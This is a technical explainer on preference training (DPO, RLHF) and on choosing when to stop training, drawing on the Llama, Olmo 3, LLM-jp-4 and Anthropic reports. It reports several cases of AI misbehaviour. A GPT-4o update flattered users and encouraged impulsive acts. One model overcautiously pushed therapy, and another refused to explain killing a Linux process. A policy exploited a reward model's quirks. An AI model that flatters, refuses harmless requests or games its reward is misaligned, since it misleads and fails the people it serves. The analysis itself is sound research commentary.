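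Anthropic had crowdworkers compare responses from its trained policies because its reward models became less reliable at high scores. The reward models had learned from few high-scoring responses. A policy trained to score well writes mostly such responses, so comparing them supplies the missing training data. Anthropic also worried that a trained policy's responses would be too alike, so it gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

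To check whether the weekly rounds helped only by adding more data, Anthropic trained two policies with identical settings, each using a reward model trained on 44,000 comparisons. For the first policy, all the comparisons came from the original collection. For the second, they were split evenly among that collection, the weekly rounds and a set in which an earlier reward model had picked the best of several responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Only a third of its comparisons came from the weekly rounds, so the rounds may not account for all of the improvement.

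An earlier policy in the same project had learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic concluded that it had overoptimized harmlessness while undertraining helpfulness. Crowdworkers had marked the *more harmful* response in the harmlessness data, so the reward model learned what to avoid, but the data had few examples of handling a sensitive request well. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

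Meta worked in the same way on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million human comparisons, collected in weekly batches, and five successive versions of the chat model. Meta collected comparisons on the latest model before each new round of tuning to keep its reward models up to date. It trained its reward models for one epoch after finding, as OpenAI had with InstructGPT, that longer training could cause overfitting.

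For most versions, Meta trained the policy by rejection sampling. The latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the next version learned to reproduce it, as in SFT. At first, each version learned only from the samples of the version before it. The third version improved overall but became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and reported that this fixed the problem, but gave no figures. Each version started from the base model, so the skill was probably lost through the training data and not through inherited parameters. Restarting the policy was the safer choice in controlled tests of rounds, but it does not protect against this kind of loss.

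Meta later added PPO after rejection sampling. It ran PPO for 200 to 400 batches of 512 responses and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. To detect overoptimization, it compared its reward models with one trained on public datasets. They did not diverge, and Meta suggests that updating the models repeatedly may have helped.

In the final evaluations, the size of Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. It was larger with Meta's own reward models than with GPT-4, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time with GPT-4 as judge. Human raters, who saw a different set of prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in about 32%, with the rest tied.

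### Llama 3 and the newest pairs

Meta switched from PPO to DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, which took less compute for large models and produced better results, especially at following instructions. Meta ran six rounds of training. In each round, human annotators compared responses from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred the better one. They could also edit that response to improve it.

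Meta trained its reward models on all its preference data, but used mainly the newest batches for DPO. Broad data helps a reward model, which must score whatever the policy writes, but DPO benefits more from pairs that resemble the current policy's responses. Meta also dropped pairs in which annotators saw little difference between the responses.

It set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the learning rate to $10^{-5}$, the same $\beta$ as Zephyr but 20 times the learning rate. Two changes to the loss were meant to keep this training stable:

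- **Masked formatting tokens.** Every response contains markers, such as the one that ends the answer. Because they appear in both chosen and rejected responses, DPO tries to make the same markers more likely and less likely at once. Meta saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and suspected this conflict. It therefore left the markers out of the DPO loss.
- **An added SFT term.** Meta added the SFT loss on the chosen responses, multiplied by 0.2. This was meant to preserve the format of the answers and to prevent likelihood displacement.

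Meta also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings, which makes the result depend less on any one run. Its description of the DPO stage does not give the number of epochs or the separate effect of each change.

### How Olmo 3's developers made their pairs

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

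For the Think models, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response, and Qwen3 0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote every rejected one. No person or AI judge compared the responses, so the labels are based on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. Some labels must be wrong, but the average difference in quality is large.

Delta learning is based on the idea that the contrast between the two responses in a preference pair matters more than the quality of either one. The model had already gained what it could from imitation during SFT, and training it further to reproduce Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse. The same answers became useful when the developers paired them with much weaker ones.

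For the Instruct models, the team also wanted pairs labeled by an AI judge. Their first attempt used GPT-4.1 to score responses from a range of newer, stronger models, and it did no better than the data from the previous Olmo generation. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the responses were good, which left little contrast. They then made sure that weak models contributed responses to every prompt, and always used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter development model:

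| Preference data | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous Olmo generation | 55.5 |
| New pairs judged by GPT | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta-learning pairs and GPT-judged pairs | 60.4 |

Lowering the quality of the rejected responses improved the model by 2 points. Combining the two kinds of pairs helped even more, because each kind improved different skills.

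### Why Olmo 3's developers tuned the amount of data

The team then varied the number of delta-learning pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval, which tests chat, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, adding pairs either did not help or lowered the scores. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still improving when the other two began to drop. Early tests with GPT-judged pairs showed similar trends.

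Ettinger and colleagues tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate. Because they trained for exactly one epoch, a smaller dataset meant a shorter run, which makes this a form of early stopping. With 128 pairs in each batch, 100,000 pairs give about 780 updates and 200,000 give about 1,560.

Training separately on each amount of data takes more compute than saving checkpoints during one long run and keeping the best, but it makes the comparison fairer because every run completes its learning rate schedule. In these runs, the learning rate rose over the first tenth of training and then fell steadily, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run would have been saved while the rate was still high.

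The decline came within a single epoch, as in the Reddit summarization experiments, so repetition cannot explain it. The likely cause is too much optimization, although the test changed the number of distinct pairs and the number of updates together. If the number of updates caused the decline, two epochs on 100,000 pairs would carry the same risk as one epoch on 200,000, without the benefit of new examples in the second epoch.

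No single amount of data was best for every task, so the developers chose the combination of dataset size and learning rate that performed best across their development benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Think model used 150,000 pairs and a peak learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$, while the Instruct model of the same size used 260,000 pairs and a peak rate of $10^{-6}$. If training is measured as the number of updates times the peak rate, the Instruct model received about 22 times as much.

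The final dataset, with 260,000 pairs, is also far larger than the size at which AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores peaked in the earlier test. It contained other kinds of pairs, which may have moved the peaks. The test therefore supports the conclusion that tasks peak at different times more strongly than the conclusion that preference training should stop at 100,000 pairs.

Even the chosen settings weakened some skills. In the 7-billion-parameter Think model, DPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 69.6 to 74.6 and the AlpacaEval 2 score from 43.9 to 50.6. During the same stage, the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9, and the MATH score fell from 94.4 to 92.4. Reinforcement learning later raised both scores above their SFT levels.

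The developers also compromised on length. In both kinds of pairs, the chosen response was often much longer than the rejected one, by more than 500 tokens in about a fifth of cases. To keep the Instruct models' answers short, they kept only those chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks, where longer working helps, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves.

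Ettinger and colleagues chose the more concise model, which also turned out to be the better starting point for reinforcement learning. Its scores improved more steadily than those of a model that had scored higher after DPO, and it finished ahead. The researchers suggest that a concise model makes better use of the limited response length allowed during reinforcement learning.

### A 2026 recipe with two epochs

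*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes Japanese and English models trained with SFT and then two epochs of DPO, with no reinforcement learning. The SFT model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Both came from the SFT model, so the pairs were on-policy when DPO began.

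| | Llama 3 | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | LLM-jp-4 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of DPO | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Epochs | Not given | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pairs | Not given | 150,000 | 260,000 | 155,000 |
| Update steps | Not given | About 1,200 | About 2,000 | About 1,200 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 5, length-normalized | 5, length-normalized | 0.5 |
| Peak learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
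| Source of responses | Recent Llama models | Two Qwen3 models | Qwen3, GPT and other models | Its own SFT model |
| Source of labels | Human annotators | Size of the model that wrote the response | Model size, plus GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b |

LLM-jp-4 was trained for two epochs on its preference pairs, but with no more updates than the one-epoch Think model, because its batches were twice as large. Comparing epochs alone would overstate the length of its training.

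The values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable either, because Olmo 3's loss divides each response's change in log probability by its length in tokens, while LLM-jp-4's sums it over the whole response. For two responses of 500 tokens, Olmo 3's value of 5 has the same effect as 0.01 in the ordinary DPO loss. LLM-jp-4's value of 0.5 therefore constrains the model much more tightly to its reference model.

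A high $\beta$ could make a second epoch less risky, because pairs that the model learned to separate in the first epoch would hardly affect the second. At $\beta = 0.5$, a pair with a log-ratio difference of 20 has a weight of about 0.00005 in the gradient. This may explain why two epochs were workable, but Liu and colleagues evaluated only the finished models, so their results do not show whether the second epoch helped.

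Developers agree more about which pairs to use than about how long to train on them. Meta dropped pairs with only a slight preference, and Olmo's developers deliberately made the rejected responses worse. The LLM-jp-4 team required a score gap of at least 2 points on a 10-point scale for most prompts. They also excluded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, and Olmo's developers limited length differences too. These choices are consistent with the experiments that linked similar responses to likelihood displacement and answers that grow longer, but none of the developers gives displacement as the reason for selecting clearer pairs.

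### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

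A made-up example shows how reweighting the signals can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.88 and the flattering one 0.66. If they count for 50%, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training starts to favor flattery even if no individual rating is mistaken.

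Before the release, the update looked good on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including most of those that tested behavior. It also did well in an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. But none of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off," and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it.

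The A/B test could not easily have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. If people give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them, a more agreeable model will do better in both training and the test. This is overoptimization against real users' judgments. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

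OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B test results were good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add an opt-in trial phase for some updates.

The episode shows that optimizing for user approval can damage a model in ways that approval ratings do not reveal. It is unclear how much of the damage came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A shorter run with the same reward might have produced a milder effect, but OpenAI published no comparison across different numbers of epochs or updates.

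### Gaps in the published record

Developers write these reports to document a model, and they rarely change one choice at a time. Llama 3 combined its loss, data selection and model averaging over six rounds, so another developer cannot tell from its success which of them to copy. Anthropic's test with equal amounts of data and Olmo 3's comparisons of preference pairs are more useful here, but neither covered extra epochs.

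Developers also keep many settings private. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o omits the weights of the reward signals and the length of training. Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of many leading models do not publish their full training process. Detailed recipes therefore come disproportionately from open models, which may differ from the leading commercial ones in size and method.

Developers publish a selective sample of their results. They usually describe the settings that worked best and seldom report how many others failed or by how much. OpenAI explained its mistake after users had experienced it, but a company has less reason to describe a bad model it caught before release. Olmo 3 is a partial exception. Its developers reported preference data that failed to help and released their data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so other researchers can run the comparisons missing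 from the report.

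## Tests of the signals used to decide when to stop

The metrics that a DPO program logs automatically are poor guides to when to stop training. In several experiments, the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest accuracy on preference pairs did not produce the best responses. Judging new responses from each checkpoint works better, but small differences in win rate are often noise.

### Three meanings of convergence

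A run may seem to have converged when the loss flattens, the model's responses stop changing, or judged quality stops improving, but any one of these can happen without the others.

The loss can look flat while the model changes a great deal, especially if $\beta$ is small. Suppose the log-ratio difference $h$ on a pair grows from 0 to 40. At $\beta = 0.001$, the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.673, although the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one grow by a factor of $2 \times 10^{17}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same change lowers the loss to 0.018.

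Late in a long run, the loss can keep falling while the responses stay the same. A model will practically never write a rejected response that has a probability of one in a billion, so reducing that probability to one in a trillion lowers the loss without visibly changing what the model writes.

Responses can keep changing after their quality levels off, for example by growing longer without becoming more useful. The average score can also stay flat while scores rise on some tasks and fall on others, as happened in Olmo 3's sweep of dataset size.

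A developer can check whether responses have stopped changing by giving the same prompts to successive checkpoints and comparing the answers. Similar answers are weak evidence for stopping if the checkpoints come from the end of a run, when the learning rate is near zero and every curve flattens.

### What each signal detects, misses and costs

| Signal | Can detect | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
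| Training loss | Crashes; failure to fit the pairs | Memorization; quality of new text | None, already logged |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Failure to generalize to new pairs | Responses outside the dataset | Scoring the held-out pairs |
| Validation loss | Large margins on wrongly ranked pairs | Responses outside the dataset | Same as held-out accuracy |
| Log probabilities of chosen and rejected responses | Likelihood displacement | Which responses gained the lost probability | None, already logged |
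| KL divergence from the original model | How far the policy has moved | Whether the change helped | Generating responses and scoring them with two models |
| Response length | Padding; collapse into very short answers | Changes in content | Generating responses |
| Diversity | Collapse onto a few similar answers | Whether those answers are good | Generating several responses per prompt |
| AI-judged win rate | Changes in quality that the judge notices | Flaws that the judge overlooks or likes | Generating responses and running a judge |
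| Human comparison | Changes in quality that people notice | Errors people cannot check; slow harms | Annotators' pay and time |
| Tests of unrelated abilities | Loss of the tested skills | Skills without a test | Running each benchmark |

The DPO trainer from Hugging Face logs the loss, accuracy, margins, log probabilities and entropy, all computed on responses in the dataset. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, but since it is computed on the dataset's text, it can miss a loss of variety in what the model writes. The trainer does not log the KL divergence or the length of new responses because DPO generates nothing during training.

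### Comparing losses between runs

Comparing the losses of models trained with different values of $\beta$, as developers often do, can be misleading. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* describes two training runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback, one with $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the other with $\beta = 0.02$ and half that learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one model's KL divergence was about three times the other's. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with another Qwen model as the judge, differed by about 14 percentage points.

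A preference pair with a log-ratio difference of $h = 100$ at $\beta = 0.01$ has the same margin, and therefore the same loss, as one with $h = 50$ at $\beta = 0.02$, even though its log-ratio difference is twice as large. On a second dataset, HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed about tenfold in KL divergence. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* addresses this by also computing each run's validation loss with $\beta$ set to 1. This makes the log-ratio differences comparable across runs, but the loss still covers only responses in the dataset.

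Training loss was more informative in the reinforcement learning experiments in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). Across many runs of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate on test prompts. The objective in these runs scored the policy's own responses, so it was much closer to a win rate than the DPO loss is. However, the same judge model labeled the training data and evaluated the results, so people might not have seen the same improvement.

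### Why trained models still misrank many pairs

The accuracy in most training logs measures change from the reference model, whereas ranking accuracy is the share of pairs on which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found ranking accuracies below 60% on most common preference datasets for several well-known models. Zephyr's accuracy on pairs from AlpacaFarm was 42%, or 54% after adjusting for response length. This is compatible with its near-perfect accuracy on its training pairs, because that figure came from different data and measured relative gains in likelihood.

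The reference model often starts with the wrong ranking. Let $c$ be its log probability for the rejected response minus its log probability for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if $h$ is at least $c$, which means that the DPO loss on the pair must satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.37 or less to correct a gap of $c = 8$, to 0.049 for a gap of 30, and to 0.007 for a gap of 50. Large gaps are common because every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a longer chosen response usually starts with a lower probability than the rejected one.

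The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B for five epochs on Anthropic's human-labeled HH pairs. When validation loss was lowest, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrong. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise.

Even perfect training would leave some of these rankings wrong. If 70% of annotators prefer the chosen response, the best $h$ at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 8.5, too small to overcome a gap of 30. But this explains little of Zephyr's low score. The researchers calculated that perfect training would have given it a median ranking accuracy of 99% across a range of $\beta$ values on the same AlpacaFarm pairs.

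High ranking accuracy is not a good stopping target either. During one epoch of DPO on Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate, as judged by GPT-4 on 500 responses, rose together at first. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that stage, so stopping at its minimum would have been too late. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* uses ranking accuracy to study training and does not recommend it as a measure of quality.

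### The lowest validation loss in the PEPO experiments

Barla and colleagues, who developed the ensemble method PEPO, found a different mismatch in ordinary DPO. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. After each epoch, Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared each model's answers to 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts with those of the SFT model it started from.

The win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher validation losses tended to go with higher win rates. Each configuration used one random seed and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, so exactly when each win rate peaked is uncertain.

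The loss can rise even as the answers improve. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and 70% of annotators prefer A to B. As before, the expected loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the margin is 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the policy then writes A 70% of the time and wins 54% of comparisons with the reference model. Raising the margin to 3 increases the loss to 0.95, because the margin now overstates how often annotators prefer A. But the policy writes A 95% of the time, and its win rate rises to 59%.

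In this case, annotators have compared every possible response, so the mismatch does not depend on missing data. *Preference learning made easy* proves more generally that lowering the DPO loss need not raise the win rate, even when training uses fresh responses throughout. The paper suggests that this is why stopping after one epoch, or choosing checkpoints by win rate, can work better than choosing them by validation loss.

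### Whether developers can monitor win rate

Barla and colleagues measured win rate after every epoch of their own experiment, which contradicts their further claim that early stopping is not an option because win rate is impossible to monitor during training. Evaluating an 8-billion-parameter PEPO model took about 30 minutes on the faster of their two GPU types, compared with 3.61 hours to train an ordinary DPO model of that size for one epoch. At that speed, one evaluation per epoch would add about 14% to the training time. Evaluating a single DPO model should take less time, because it generates answers faster than a PEPO ensemble.

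Hugging Face's ready-made *WinRateCallback* generates responses at each evaluation step of a DPO run, has a judge compare them with the reference model's, and records the win rate in the training log. Developers can instead save checkpoints and judge them after the run. This wastes some training if the best checkpoint came early, but they may still choose the same checkpoint.

The claim is right in a narrower sense, because win rate has to be measured separately from the DPO loss, and measuring it frequently is slow. Four evaluations per epoch at the speed above would take two hours, more than half as long as the training. Using 200 prompts instead of 805 would save time but double the standard error.

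### When a falling log probability is a warning

One small study supports watching the chosen responses' log probability. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle simulated customer-service requests. The 161 preference pairs came from the model's own successful and failed attempts, which Tang filtered using the benchmark's records of correct actions.

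Tang compared 16 DPO configurations. Performance improved in those that kept the average implied reward of the chosen responses positive, meaning that the trained model gave these responses a higher probability than the reference model did. When this reward was negative, the model lost abilities it had before training, despite larger margins. Tang judged the sign of the chosen reward a better guide for selecting checkpoints than margin or accuracy.

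In the Reddit summarization experiments, by contrast, win rates rose for a while even as chosen responses became less likely. The difference may be because a post has many good summaries, so probability can move from one to another without harm, while a customer-service request may have only one correct next action.

Tang's evidence is also limited. The best configuration did better than the agent without DPO on 40 airline and retail tasks and worse on 25. If DPO had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The training pairs came from the same benchmark, so the results don't show how the model would handle new tasks. A fall in the chosen log probability is a good reason to read some of the model's responses, but it isn't enough reason to stop training.

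### Checks on the model's own responses

The KL divergence is most useful as a warning sign. As Lambert points out in *Over Optimization*, a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model, but no single value is a safe limit for every run. Sudden changes in length and diversity are also easier to interpret than targets for them, because an answer may grow longer by becoming more complete, and a model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers.

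For reinforcement learning against a reward model, Anthropic used a check that required no new labels. It split its human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. The check can reveal when a policy is exploiting one reward model's quirks, but not when it is exploiting a bias that both models learned from the annotators.

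Human comparisons can catch flaws that an AI judge shares with the policy, but they too need many prompts. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 780 comparisons. People also miss some problems, as OpenAI found when users in its A/B test liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Tests of unrelated abilities should include harmless requests that a model might refuse. Lambert describes an early chat model that would not explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Developers should also check a lower benchmark score before blaming training for it. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to reproducing the institute's models, warns that scores on the reading benchmark DROP can be lower when the scoring program fails to extract the answer.

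### Stopping rules

The simplest rule is to fix the number of updates in advance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for runs on HelpSteer3. The researchers checked the validation loss during training but reported the final checkpoint regardless. This avoids picking a checkpoint that scored well by chance, although the preset number of updates may be wrong for the data.

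Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, trained reward models for simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, using artificial preferences and demonstrations. They stopped training when the training loss had changed by less than 10% from the previous step three times in a row, with a limit of 256 epochs on the smallest data source.

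Brown and colleagues say this rule balances learning from a small dataset against overfitting. It suits their setup because they collect new data and resume training the reward model several times. However, they also tested a competing method that learned from preferences and demonstrations together. Compared with fixed numbers of epochs, a variable number gave that method the best average reward in one of four tasks and clearly the worst in another.

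The same rule could stop a DPO run within the first four updates. The loss starts at 0.693 for every pair and changes by far less than 10% per update while the learning rate warms up, so the third small change could come that early. A rule for DPO would have to compare averages over much longer intervals, and it would still detect only a flat loss.

### How much of a difference is noise

If a judge picks a winner for each of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of a win rate $p$ is

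$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} = 0.018$$

for a rate of 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. This is 1.8 percentage points, so a model exactly as good as its opponent would score between about 46.5% and 53.5% in 95% of such tests. Getting the standard error down to 1 point would take 2,500 prompts.

For two checkpoints tested on separate sets of 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces it. If only the first checkpoint beats the comparison model on $b$ prompts and only the second does on $c$ prompts, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is

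$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the two outcomes differ on 20% of the prompts, split evenly, this comes to 1.6 points, so a gap of 1 or 2 points between neighboring checkpoints could easily be due to chance.

Retraining with a different random seed can also change the score, as Ai2 notes about its own DPO models, and adding prompts does not reduce that variation.

### Why the best of many checkpoints looks too good

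Choosing the highest score favors checkpoints that were lucky on the test prompts. Suppose several checkpoints are equally good, each with a true win rate of 50%. The table gives the average amount by which the highest of their measured win rates would exceed 50% on 805 prompts:

| Number of checkpoints | If their errors are independent | If any two have different outcomes on 20% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
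| 3 | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 6 | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 2.1 points |

The inflation is smaller when one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on the choice. Barla and colleagues compared each method at its best epoch, and they used the same 805 prompts to choose that epoch and to report the score. PEPO's 76.1% win rate with the Llama model is therefore probably a little high, as are the scores of the methods it beat.

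A second set of prompts removes this bias, because luck on the first set does not carry over, but it does not correct for the judge's preferences. If the judge rates long answers higher, the checkpoint with the longest answers may win on both sets. Using a different judge for the second test makes this less likely, especially if the first judge also labeled the training data. Two AI judges can still share a bias, so someone should also read a sample of the answers.

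### Choosing a checkpoint from an invented log

The numbers below are invented. They describe a DPO run with $\beta = 0.1$, tested on 2,000 held-out pairs, 805 chat prompts and 2,000 math questions. An AI judge compares the chat answers with the SFT model's.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Held-out accuracy | Change in chosen log probability | KL divergence | Average length in tokens | Win rate | Math score |
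|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | – | 0 | 0 | 210 | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 68% | +1 | 3 | 225 | 57.0% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 71% | −4 | 8 | 240 | 62.1% | 47.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 72% | −11 | 15 | 255 | 65.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 72% | −19 | 24 | 275 | 66.2% | 46.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 73% | −30 | 39 | 340 | 66.8% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 73% | −41 | 58 | 410 | 64.5% | 41.0% |

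1. **Find where the signals disagree.** Training loss is lowest at epoch 3, validation loss at epoch 1 and win rate highest at epoch 2.5. The chosen log probability starts to fall before epoch 1, while the win rate is still climbing. Held-out accuracy barely changes after epoch 1.
2. **Allow for noise in the win rate.** Each of the higher win rates has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the judge cannot reliably separate epochs 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Epoch 1 is 4.7 points below the top score, which is probably a real difference. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have been too early.
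3. **Rule out checkpoints with clear damage.** By epoch 2.5, the math score has fallen 3.9 points from its starting value, more than twice the standard error of that difference. Answers are also 24% longer than at epoch 2, with almost no gain in win rate. This rules out epochs 2.5 and 3.
4. **Prefer the earlier of two similar checkpoints.** The best remaining win rate is 66.2%, at epoch 2. The earliest checkpoint within one standard error of it is epoch 1.5, at 65.0%. That model has also moved less from its starting point, so it is the one to keep.
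5. **Test the choice again.** On 805 new prompts with a different judge, the epoch 1.5 model wins 62.9% of comparisons with the SFT model. This is the figure to report.

The second score is 2.1 points lower than the first. The new prompts may be harder for this model, or the new judge may rate its answers lower. Scoring the original answers with the new judge would help separate the two explanations.
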